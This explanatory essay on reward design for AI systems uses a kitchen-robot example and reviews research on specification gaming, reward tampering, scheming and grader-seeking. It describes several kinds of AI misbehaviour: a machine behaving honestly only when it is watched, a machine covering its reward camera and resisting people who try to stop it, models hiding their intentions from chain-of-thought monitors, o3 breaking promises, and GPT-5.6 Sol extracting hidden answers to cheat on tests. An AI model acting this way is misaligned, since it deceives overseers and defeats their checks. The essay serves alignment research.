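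Singh and colleagues searched through rewards that could depend on both hunger and thirst. The best ones favoured not being thirsty, and machines trained on them achieved higher fitness than machines trained on the fitness score. Drinking alone doesn't raise the fitness score, so an untrained machine has to stumble on the whole sequence of drinking, walking to the food and eating before it learns that water matters. With thirst included, the machine is rewarded as soon as it drinks.

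Including thirst in the reward helped because the learner was limited, even though the designers still counted only hunger. A machine that could work out the best plan from the rules of the grid would do just as well with a reward based on hunger alone. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis develop this point by separating the designer's goals from the goals given to the machine. They argue that well-chosen internal rewards can make up for some of a machine's limitations.

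The weight on thirst also has to be right. Suppose a machine gets 1 point for each step without hunger and b points for each step without thirst. Over 20 steps, it could go back and forth between food and water, with 5 steps free of hunger and 12 free of thirst, scoring 5 + 12b. Or it could stay beside the water and be free of thirst for 18 steps, scoring 18b. If b is 0.1, going back and forth scores higher, 6.2 to 1.8. If b is 1, staying by the water scores higher, 18 to 17, and the machine never eats.

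Singh and colleagues could find good weights by trying many rewards and measuring the fitness each one produced. Designers of a kitchen robot can do this only if they already have a reliable score for a good dinner, because the framework doesn't provide one. With such a score, they can use the framework to test whether training on smell or battery charge helps the robot score higher.

### What a sweetener gets past

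Adding a sense to the reward gives the machine another number to raise, and sometimes there is an easy way to raise it without getting what the sense normally detects. For example, acesulfame K tastes sweet to people but provides no sugar.

Suppose the designers worry that diners' scores arrive too slowly, so they give the robot 2 points for each point of flavour and 1 for each point on a sweetness meter. Baked apples get 8 for flavour and 5 for sweetness. The same apples soaked in sweetener get 6 and 10. The plain apples win 16 to 12 on flavour alone, but the soaked apples win 22 to 21 when the meter is included. If the designers had used the meter for shaping, the diners' preference would still have decided which apples won.

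Designers could instead measure something closer to what matters, as the mouse's gut does, but researchers have fooled the gut too. Tan and colleagues gave mice a chemical relative of glucose that the body can't use for energy, and the mice came to prefer it over sweetener, just as they prefer glucose. So the gut was responding to the molecule and not to its calories, although the 2008 study had attributed the preference it found to calories. The opposite error occurs with fructose, which contains energy but produced no such preference. Buchanan and colleagues used light to stimulate the gut's sensor cells directly each time a mouse drank sucralose, and the mouse drank more of it.

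Each of these signals stands in for something later in a chain. Dayan suggests that the chain may go further, and that an animal may have no outside reward at all. Instead, evolution may have supplied a way to estimate something like expected lifetime from the state of the body, and changes in that estimate may serve as reward. This is speculative, but it fits the finding that researchers can fool even the gut.

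A second input can still help if it fails in different circumstances from the first. For example, a sweetener tastes like sugar, but the gut doesn't detect it as sugar. How much the second input helps depends on how the designers combine the two. Suppose a dessert made with sweetener gets 10 for taste and 0 for nutrition, while fruit gets 6 and 3. If the reward is the sum of the scores, the dessert gets the higher reward, 10 to 9. If the reward is the lower score, the fruit gets the higher reward, 3 to 0, because a high score on one input can't make up for a low score on the other.

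Whether a sweetener counts as cheating also depends on what people want. A diabetic guest who asks for saccharin in the custard wants sweetness without sugar, and a robot that provides it has done its job. Adding a sugar meter to make sure that desserts were "really" sweet would have prevented the robot from meeting this request.

### Deciding whether to add an input

These cases suggest three questions for designers to ask about any candidate input. Would a difference in this quantity change which outcome they prefer, if everything else stayed the same? Does another input already carry the information? Can the machine change the reading without changing what is being measured?

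Here is how some inputs for the kitchen robot might fare:

| Input | Changes which dinner is better? | Already covered? | Can the robot fake it? | Sensible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diners' flavour scores | Yes | No | Sometimes, by pressing or flattering them | Reward |
| Odour sensor in the pan | No, once the diners have eaten | Yes, by their scores | Easily | Observation or shaping |
| Peanut test on the served dish | Yes, for the allergic guest | No | Yes, if it picks the sample | Reward |
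| Carbon monoxide reading | Yes | No | Yes, if it can move the detector | Reward, plus a separate cut-off |
| The robot's battery charge | Only through late or missing dinners | Mostly | With difficulty | Observation or shaping |

The first question rules out many sensors as inputs to the reward. If two dinners please the diners equally and have the same effects on their health, nobody cares that one gave off more of some aromatic compound. The robot may still need the sensor's readings as observations.

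The second question is meant to prevent double counting. Diners already take smell into account when they score flavour, so a separate reward for aroma would give smell more weight than they do. But another input can be needed even when a flavour score seems to cover everything about how food affects the person eating it. A trace of peanut, for example, might not alter the taste at all, and a score that falls after an allergic reaction comes too late to protect the guest.

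People can report flavour for themselves, so the strongest case for putting a chemical sense in this robot's reward is that it could pick up substances they can't reliably detect. Carbon monoxide has no smell, and nobody at the table can taste a trace of peanut reliably enough to protect someone with an allergy. A list of reward inputs copied from the human senses would leave out both.

A "yes" to the third question doesn't always rule an input out. The designers still need the peanut test, even though the robot could cheat by sampling a clean corner of the dish. To prevent that, they can have a person take the sample, or choose the spot at random after the robot has finished cooking. An odour sensor isn't worth that trouble, because a false reading matters much less when it only guides the cooking or earns points that the robot later loses.

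## What a reward can detect, and whether the machine comes to want it

Suppose the household has settled every exchange rate, remembered the allergy and picked the right inputs, so that its reward function describes a good dinner exactly. The robot could still turn out badly, because two other steps can fail. Somebody or something has to notice what happened at each dinner before the function can score it, and training has to turn those scores into a robot that pursues good dinners.

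### A penalty for getting caught

Developers who want an honest machine will probably penalize it for lying. But they can penalize only the lies they discover, so in practice they penalize it for getting caught. Byrnes uses this as his main example in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), and argues that a capable machine will learn to avoid getting caught.

Say the kitchen robot has to check every label for nuts and then report that it has done so. Checking takes two minutes, which costs 0.2 points. A supervisor reviews the video of one dinner in ten and subtracts a penalty if the report is false. Three robots would get these average scores per dinner:

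| What the robot does | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every label | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Never checks and always claims to | −1 | −100 |
| Checks only when the supervisor will review the video | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The robot that checks only under supervision does best, and making the penalty a hundred times larger changes nothing because the robot never incurs it. In the table, this robot always knows which dinners the supervisor will review. If it misjudged one reviewed dinner in a hundred, its average under the larger penalty would fall to about −1.02, and honest checking would do better.

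Byrnes argues that training reinforces "follow the rules" inconsistently, because breaking a rule sometimes brings a reward, while it reinforces "follow the rules unless I can get away with it" every time. He adds that a machine may not learn the first rule just because it is simpler, since game-playing programs already learn exceptions, such as that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

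Developers can also set traps, offering the machine fake chances to misbehave and penalizing it when it takes one. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the machine wants. He compares it to a prisoner who still wants to leave after the guards have caught and punished him several times. If a riot breaks out, the guards are dead and a bus is waiting outside, he will get on the bus. The comparison is a little unfair, since the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him, whereas training forms what the machine wants. Byrnes would answer that the machine has already broken rules unnoticed and earned reward for it.

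### One photograph, two pies

A more observant supervisor would help, but there is a limit to what anyone can tell from a camera. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner imagines an ideal judge, moral and intelligent, who considers each image from the machine's camera at length and gives it a score. Even this judge can't score a black image, because it doesn't show what is happening, and can't tell whether a picture of people dying is real or a perfect fake.

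A robot takes 40 minutes to brown a pie and 20 to varnish one, and the two pies look the same in a photograph. The robot loses 0.1 points for each minute it spends. A judge who sees only the photograph gives both pies the same score, s, so the robot gets s − 4 for browning and s − 2 for varnishing. Varnishing scores higher whatever s is, so a wiser judge wouldn't help.

The same reward would work well in a kitchen without varnish. Turner concludes that nobody can tell whether a reward is safe just by reading it, because its effects depend on what the machine can do in its surroundings. The discussion under his essay gives the example of a robot meant to gather the blue blocks in a room. Rewarding it for seeing blue might work if it can only move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint.

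The argument applies only to machines that plan far ahead, can't see the whole world, and get a reward based on just what they see at that moment. Turner notes that the problem disappears if the machine can observe everything (he relies on a theorem for finite worlds without chance), and that it shrinks when people judge longer stretches of behaviour. A judge who watched the whole video would probably see the tin of varnish. The household can also taste the pie. The argument is therefore strong against scoring single photographs and much weaker against asking diners, although diners can't detect some things either, such as the trace of peanut.

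### A card in front of the camera

A machine could also interfere with the equipment that delivers its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced machine would have a reason to do this even if the original signal were perfect. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the machine receives that number as its reward.

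Two explanations fit everything the machine has experienced. Its reward might be the number on the box or the number the camera records. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the machine holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The first explanation predicts a reward of 0.6 and the second a reward of 1. The machine gets 1, so it correctly learns that its reward is the number the camera records. Its best plan is then to leave the card there and stop anyone from removing it.

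The same problem arises when a person sends rewards by hand. The machine may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the person, and as Cohen and his co-authors write, "no observation can refute that". A University of Oxford news page gives the strongest form of their conclusion, that a sufficiently advanced machine of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. It would compete for energy because a little more could always make the card a little more secure.

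This depends on several assumptions. The machine has to think of the second explanation, and Cohen and colleagues assume that it will be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment. It must not start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended, and it must expect to lose little reward by trying the experiment with the card. It also needs a way to reach the camera and, for the worst outcomes, to overcome people who object. A Go program can do none of this. The most important objection is that the argument is about a machine that is trying to get reward, and training might not produce one.

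Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem and have concerns about all of them. The machine could care only about the near future, imitate people, choose among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best, be averse to risk, or infer people's goals from their behaviour.

The machine could also alter the reward function itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this to a 1954 experiment in which researchers put electrodes into rats' brains to increase reward directly. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a language model wrote an answer and graded it between 0 and 1, and the grade was its reward. The model could get the maximum by writing nonsense and giving itself a 1, and the experiments found inflated grades. This shows that training will lead a model to exploit a reward it controls,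 but the experiment gave the model that control, so it didn't have to break into anything to get it.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose that a machine should judge every plan by its current reward function. If the kitchen robot considers replacing its formula with one that always returns 1,000, it should use the current formula to score a future in which it no longer cooks. That score would be low, so it leaves the formula alone. But this doesn't protect the camera, because a fake reading scores as well as a real one under the current formula.

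A commenter on Turner's essay suggested a remedy for that too: scoring what the machine believes about the world. A robot that knows it has varnished the pie would then get the score for a varnished pie, whatever the camera shows. But it is hard to find "varnished pie" among the concepts a machine has learned for itself. Another participant asked whether anyone could build a machine that maximizes diamonds this way. It might instead produce strange objects that activate its internal concept of a diamond, much as image classifiers can mislabel slightly altered photographs.

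### Rewards that read thoughts

Byrnes divides reward functions according to whether they use information from inside the machine. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Examples are the score in Go, people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, and the kitchen robot's peanut test. Other rewards also depend on what the machine is thinking. One existing example is a reward for curiosity, and Byrnes believes many human social instincts work this way.

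In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he explains how, using a spider as an example. Genes can build a brain circuit that reacts to the sight of a big spider, but not one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa. If the brain's penalty depended only on what was in view, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. He thinks a learned predictor also triggers the penalty when someone just thinks about the spider.

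He explains compassion similarly. Suppose an all-powerful being offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he agrees to the destruction of a distant planet full of happy aliens, and nobody will ever find out. He would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is immediately unpleasant. In his account, the brain learns what suffering looks like when other people are present and stops updating that knowledge when they aren't, so people don't learn that harming absent friends is fine.

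Byrnes claims that behaviour-only rewards will eventually lead to scheming, by which he means that a machine pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to do something terrible, such as taking over the world. The largest step in his argument is from small lies to world domination, and for this he relies on instrumental convergence. For example, a secret copy on the internet could buy computing power for a machine that wants to win video games, or hire ghostwriters for one that wants to write a great scientific paper. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find the strategy with the highest reward.

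A commenter objected that supervisors can be imperfect as long as the machine can't exploit them systematically, and that AI assistants could help them keep up as machines improve. The kitchen robot example supports this, because although the robot misjudged one review in a hundred, it did better by being honest when the penalty was large enough. Byrnes answers that his claim is about what the machine would like to do if it were sure of getting away with it. He compares the machine to a child who enjoys climbing trees and sincerely wants to go to outer space. Parents can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but they can't stop the child from wanting to go. Limiting the claim to what the machine wants makes it easier to defend and less alarming, since supervision might still prevent the harm.

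Another objection is that training rewards a machine for what happens within a limited time, so it would reinforce only power-seeking that brings quick results. Byrnes replies that plans can reach far beyond past experience, citing his ten-year-old's 30-year career plan. That example shows long-term goals can develop, but not that they must. The commenter thought the argument supported "this might happen" better than "this is doomed", which seems right.

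Rewards based on people's ratings also depend only on behaviour, but Byrnes again makes an exception for present-day chatbots, because they learn mostly from human text. He worries more about training that rewards models for solving problems with checkable answers, and says models trained this way have often lied and cheated.

The strongest objection to Byrnes's distinction is that a machine could learn to fake an internal signal too. A robot penalized for deceptive thoughts might learn to deceive people without having the thoughts that set off the detector. Byrnes partly agrees, and thinks that curiosity, which is an internal reward, makes machines harder to control. He is also dissatisfied that his essay doesn't explain exactly when his argument wouldn't apply to an internal reward. He makes a reasonable case that rewards based only on behaviour are risky, but his argument that reading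 a machine's thoughts would fix them is much less developed.

Engineers have begun to use internal features as rewards. *Features as Rewards* (2026) scores a language model's corrections with a probe, a small program that estimates something from a network's internal activity. The reward is the probe's estimate, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 to reduce noise, but an illegible correction gets −0.2. This shows that such a reward is practical, but it doesn't show that the reward would prevent scheming.

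### Leaving out the chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, is often the most readable evidence of what it is thinking. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it doesn't give this reasoning to its automated graders, because rewarding models for how their reasoning looks could teach them to hide what they are doing.

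*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) follows the same practice. It cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor that read a model's chain of thought detected cheating on programming tasks far better than one that saw only the model's actions. A model trained to satisfy the monitor learned to hide its intentions.

Designers can let a model's reasoning affect its reward by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found that some of its graders had mistakenly been given the chain of thought. OpenAI presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

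Designers may therefore leave an input out of the reward to keep that input trustworthy. This is also a practical reason for caution about Byrnes's proposal. If the household wants to know whether the robot is planning to deceive it, a detector that has never affected the robot's reward is more reliable than one the robot has spent years learning to satisfy.

### The coin at the end of the level

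Even with a correct reward that detects everything, a machine can learn the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a famous example of this goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They rewarded it for collecting the coin, which was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and often left the coin behind.

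On every training level, "get the coin" and "run to the right" led to the same reward. The designers couldn't have distinguished between the two goals with more practice on those levels or with a better reward function, since this one already rewarded what they wanted. They needed levels with the coin in other places. Adding those levels is easy once somebody has noticed the problem, but a company training a kitchen robot would have to guess which of the thousands of regularities in its test kitchens won't hold in people's homes.

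If training continued on the new levels, the agent would get no reward when it missed the coin and would gradually learn to look for it. Byrnes points out that this correction comes only after the agent has acted. That may be too late if the agent has copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

He thinks the clearest examples of goal misgeneralization are human. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. In his terms, the brain's reward function would score the drug highly, but the learned value function gives the plan to take it a low value before the person has ever tried the drug. Some people even take medicines that make alcohol or opioids less rewarding, which edits their reward function to match their goals. Most of us would approve, but someone who had designed the reward function and wanted people to follow it would see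 the same behaviour as a failure.

### Reward as a chisel

The drug example suggests that reward and goals can be very different. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner argued that people are wrong to imagine reward as a prize the machine is after. Reward is a quantity that the training procedure uses to adjust the machine, and he describes it as chiselling patterns of thought and behaviour into the machine. He no longer endorses his essay about camera images, because it treated reward functions as specifying goals.

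A very simple learner shows what he means. Suppose the kitchen robot chooses between stew and a sandwich by keeping a score for each. Both scores start at 0, so each meal has a 50 percent chance. A standard learning rule raises the score of the meal it has just made by

learning rate × reward × (1 − the probability of making that meal)

and lowers the other score by the same amount. If the robot makes stew, gets a reward of 10 and has a learning rate of 0.1, the stew's score rises to 0.5 and the sandwich's falls to −0.5. The chance of stew next time is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 percent. With a reward of 2, it would have been 55 percent.

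The reward determined how far the scores moved, but the robot now contains only two numbers, and neither represents reward. It has only become more likely to make stew. So the fact that reward shaped a machine doesn't show that the machine wants reward.

A machine might still come to want reward. Unlike a robot with two numbers, a language model that has read about reinforcement learning can think about its training. An account of AI motivation from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, lists three predictions: powerful AIs will pursue reward itself, they will have a mixture of habits instilled by reward, or they will have almost arbitrary long-term goals. All three kinds of machine could do very well in training, so developers can't tell from good training results which kind they have built.

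### What models do when their beliefs change

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test whether a model wants to satisfy its grader or to do what its developers intend. The two kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers changed what the models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and transcripts, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. The documents describe only these preferences, not how any AI behaves, so the models can't copy an example.

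The researchers tested early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each copy then got a programming task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when they said it rewards honesty |
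|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version could be very honest, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. Across 14 tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training continued. When the documents described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, the results changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that the later models had simply become better at absorbing the documents' contents.

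Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had given an open model, gpt-oss-120b, training which taught it to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On one preference about coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the representation played a part in the model's decisions.

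These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that trained models won't care about reward. They fit the weaker view that training can make a model care about reward, and that more training can strengthen this. They don't justify a stronger conclusion, because the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the trend was much weaker on some tests than on others. Training on invented documents might also have changed the models in other ways, and the method doesn't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

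Khursheed and colleagues' results look more like chiselling. They trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a constitution that included rules against helping with serious harm and against gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of such requests, compared with 82 percent for the model without that training. After 120 steps, the difference had nearly disappeared. When the researchers also kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65 percent.

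The constitution did change how the models explained themselves. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, they argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without the constitution argued this way 34 percent of the time. So the constitution-trained models still had the rules in some form and learned to reason around them. This could happen without a model thinking about its grader, because each rewarded answer made similar answers more likely, as each bowl of stew did for the kitchen robot.

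Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that developers find out which kind of model they have by honestly offering it full control of its training process inside an isolated computer. A model that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to scrap it afterwards. But it may not believe the offer. If developers train models to pass the test, they may get one that has learned to distrust such offers, or one that gives up reward now to stay in use.

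### What a perfect reward would be worth

If a machine has come to pursue its reward, a perfect reward function is valuable only while the scoring works and the machine believes it is being scored. The late version of o3 kept its promises when it thought honesty would be rewarded. Such a model would also need a perfect grader, one it believed was still scoring it when the developers were away.

If the machine has learned habits instead, it may behave well when nobody is scoring it. A perfect reward function would then reinforce the right habits, but only in situations that came up in training. The CoinRun agent already had the right reward, and moving the coin around during training would have helped much more than refining the reward function.

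Designers would want the machine's goals to match a perfect reward as closely as possible, but if the reward is flawed, a looser match could protect them, as it protects the person who never tries the drug. Byrnes worries that long training fits the goals to the reward too well, so that the machine exploits every error in it. Stopping training early might prevent this, but the machine's goals would then depend on the order of its experiences and might extend to new situations in unexpected ways.

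In a reply under *Reward Function Design*, a commenter asks why designers who could write the right motivation perfectly in code would use it as a reward. They could build it directly into the machine's planning system, avoiding the risk that training produces some other goal. The kitchen robot would then certainly aim for a good dinner, but it would still need a way to tell a browned pie from a varnished one.

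## How designers' rewards have held up in practice

Nobody has written a perfect reward function for making dinner, but researchers have written many for simpler jobs and recorded what went wrong. They have also found jobs where a very short reward function worked.

### A block, a boat and a full fridge

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe a robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block, and the robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

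If the blocks are the same size, turning the red block over raises its bottom face to the same height as stacking it on the blue one. Both results then earn the same reward, and turning a block over is far easier than stacking it. A fuller rule would also require the red block to be the right way up and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue one. Those conditions are easy to add once somebody has seen the upturned block. The designers could probably have specified a complete reward here, but they missed two conditions in a task that takes one sentence to describe.

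By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of systems that earned reward without doing what their designers intended. In one, people judged whether a robotic hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it seemed to be holding the object. In another, a simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The list can't show how common the problem is, because people submit only the failures.

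The list also includes the boat-racing program that circled for points. Its designers wanted it to finish quickly, but they gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. They meant the blocks as hints, but didn't use the kind of shaping that takes the points back later.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains why even a small hint can do this. In its main example, a machine gets a small reward for waiting at a stepping stone and a large one for reaching the real goal, but after reaching the goal it gets nothing for a long time. It therefore gets more reward on average by never leaving the stepping stone.

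Suppose a kitchen robot's designers give it 100 points for cooking dinner and add 5 points for every hour the fridge is full. Cooking empties the fridge, and refilling it takes the robot the rest of the day. If the robot cooks once a day, it earns 100 points for dinner and 5 for the one hour the fridge is full, a total of 105. If it never cooks, it earns 120 points a day. The robot therefore scores higher by never cooking, even though the hourly bonus is only a twentieth of the reward for dinner.

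### Rewards that favour a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for flawed reward functions across a whole field instead of collecting striking examples. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten in detail, usually by writing to the researchers.

One of their checks needs no training and compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Practically everyone would rather leave the car parked, so a sound reward function should give that trip a higher total reward. Nine of the ten papers contained enough information for the comparison, and in seven of those nine, the reward function gave the crash the higher total.

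Knox's slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how easily a reward function can rank a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked. If a car earns 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for crashing, four good stretches followed by a crash earn 3 points, while staying parked earns 0.

The two reward functions that passed had a subtler fault. If a successful trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, the outcomes are in the right order, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 9 − 5 = 4, more than it would score by staying parked. Driving and parking score the same on average at one crash in six trips. If the designers wanted the car to stay parked whenever it would crash more than once in 500,000 trips, a crash would have to score about −5 million.

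Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even rate for the nine published rewards. Even the strictest would have allowed a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as they would expect of a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

Even if designers set a large enough penalty, the learning algorithm may shrink it. Knox warns about clipping, in which the algorithm cuts very large rewards and penalties down to a fixed limit. If the limit is 1, a crash scored at −1,000,000 is reduced to −1 and counts for no more than an arrival scored at +1.

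These rewards came from research papers, and one was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. Researchers also have a reason to keep the crash penalty low, since a car that has just started learning crashes constantly and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true level as the car improves.

They found no loopholes as blatant as the boat's. They suspect that designers had noticed such behaviour in testing and adjusted the reward until it stopped. All eight teams that described their process said they used trial and error. This probably explains how so many rewards could rank a crash above a parked car without anyone noticing. The designers were checking how the car drove, and an error in the reward doesn't show in its driving until a learner exploits it.

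### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested how well this method works. They paid 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, to spend an hour on the Hungry–Thirsty grid, where a machine has to avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

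A complete reward, which gave 1 point for each step without hunger and nothing otherwise, was available from the start. Every algorithm on offer could learn from it, but 97 percent of the participants added hints of their own.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward. 83 percent of the rewards led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 percent did when they were in opposite corners.

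Most participants ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One chose 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The machine adds up these sensible-looking numbers over time, so it does best by staying beside the water and never eating, as also happens when the weight on thirst is too high.

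Booth and colleagues also tested whether people had fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. They trained three standard algorithms on every reward a participant had tried, and called the final choice overfitted if one of the participant's other rewards did much better with at least one of the three. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68 percent) had overfitted. One person tried a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm, then submitted another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

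This is a broad definition of overfitting, because a reward could work well with the participant's own algorithm and still count as overfit. But a larger test supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well one algorithm performed with them, changed the algorithm's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A reward's success in testing may therefore depend heavily on settings that somebody will later change.

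The study covered one small grid, and engineers with months might do better than students with an hour. But the participants had a correct score to start from, which designers of a household robot wouldn't have. Trial and error is also normal practice. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92 percent had used it to design their most recent reward function.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) tested a remedy for rewards that work in one layout and fail in another. Participants used sliders to design either one reward for several environments at once or a separate reward for each. A program then combined the separate rewards, using the same kind of reasoning that Alice's robot applied to lava. Designing separate rewards took less time and led to better behaviour. The test used small grid worlds, so it is unclear how much the method would help with a whole kitchen.

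### When the learner gets stronger

Trial and error can remove only the flaws that the current learner finds. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, asked what happens when a stronger learner trains on the same reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations (traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid) and trained networks of different sizes on each reward. The largest networks had at least a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest.

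| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true goal? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
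| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Medical risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

When a reward uses average speed instead of journey time, behaviour can change suddenly as networks get larger. Suppose 19 cars are on a highway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, everyone slows to 50 kilometres an hour. If it stops on the ramp, the others stay at 60 and the average is 57, so the reward is higher even though the stopped car's passenger never arrives. Smaller networks let the car join, but larger ones stopped it, so a designer who had tested only the smaller networks would not have seen the problem.

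Such a reward need not be obviously bad. In most of the simulations, the flawed reward tended to rise and fall with the true one, yet larger networks still learned behavior that raised the flawed reward without raising the true one.

Four of the rewards did not lower the true score as the networks grew. In Riverraid, larger networks that lost points for shooting survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the true score. However, one of the four, which put too little weight on smooth movement, eventually lowered the true score when training ran longer.

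The insulin result is more debatable. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but raised the total cost. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they judged it from the perspective of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. Somebody with good insurance might prefer the larger network. In that case, the designers have to decide whose goal to use, and better measurement wouldn't settle that.

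Pan and colleagues planted the flaws themselves, so we can't infer from five failures out of nine how often ordinary rewards fail. But their experiment is good evidence that the same reward can be safe with a weak learner and harmful with a strong one, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes would lead us to expect. It also shows that people may get little warning. The researchers tried to detect bad networks automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted network, but each detector they reported scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tests, where guessing scores 50 percent.

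### Three scores for one model

Recent models find flaws in scoring that nobody put there deliberately. In June 2026, METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

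METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
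| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It has very few tasks long enough to determine the higher figures precisely. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more.

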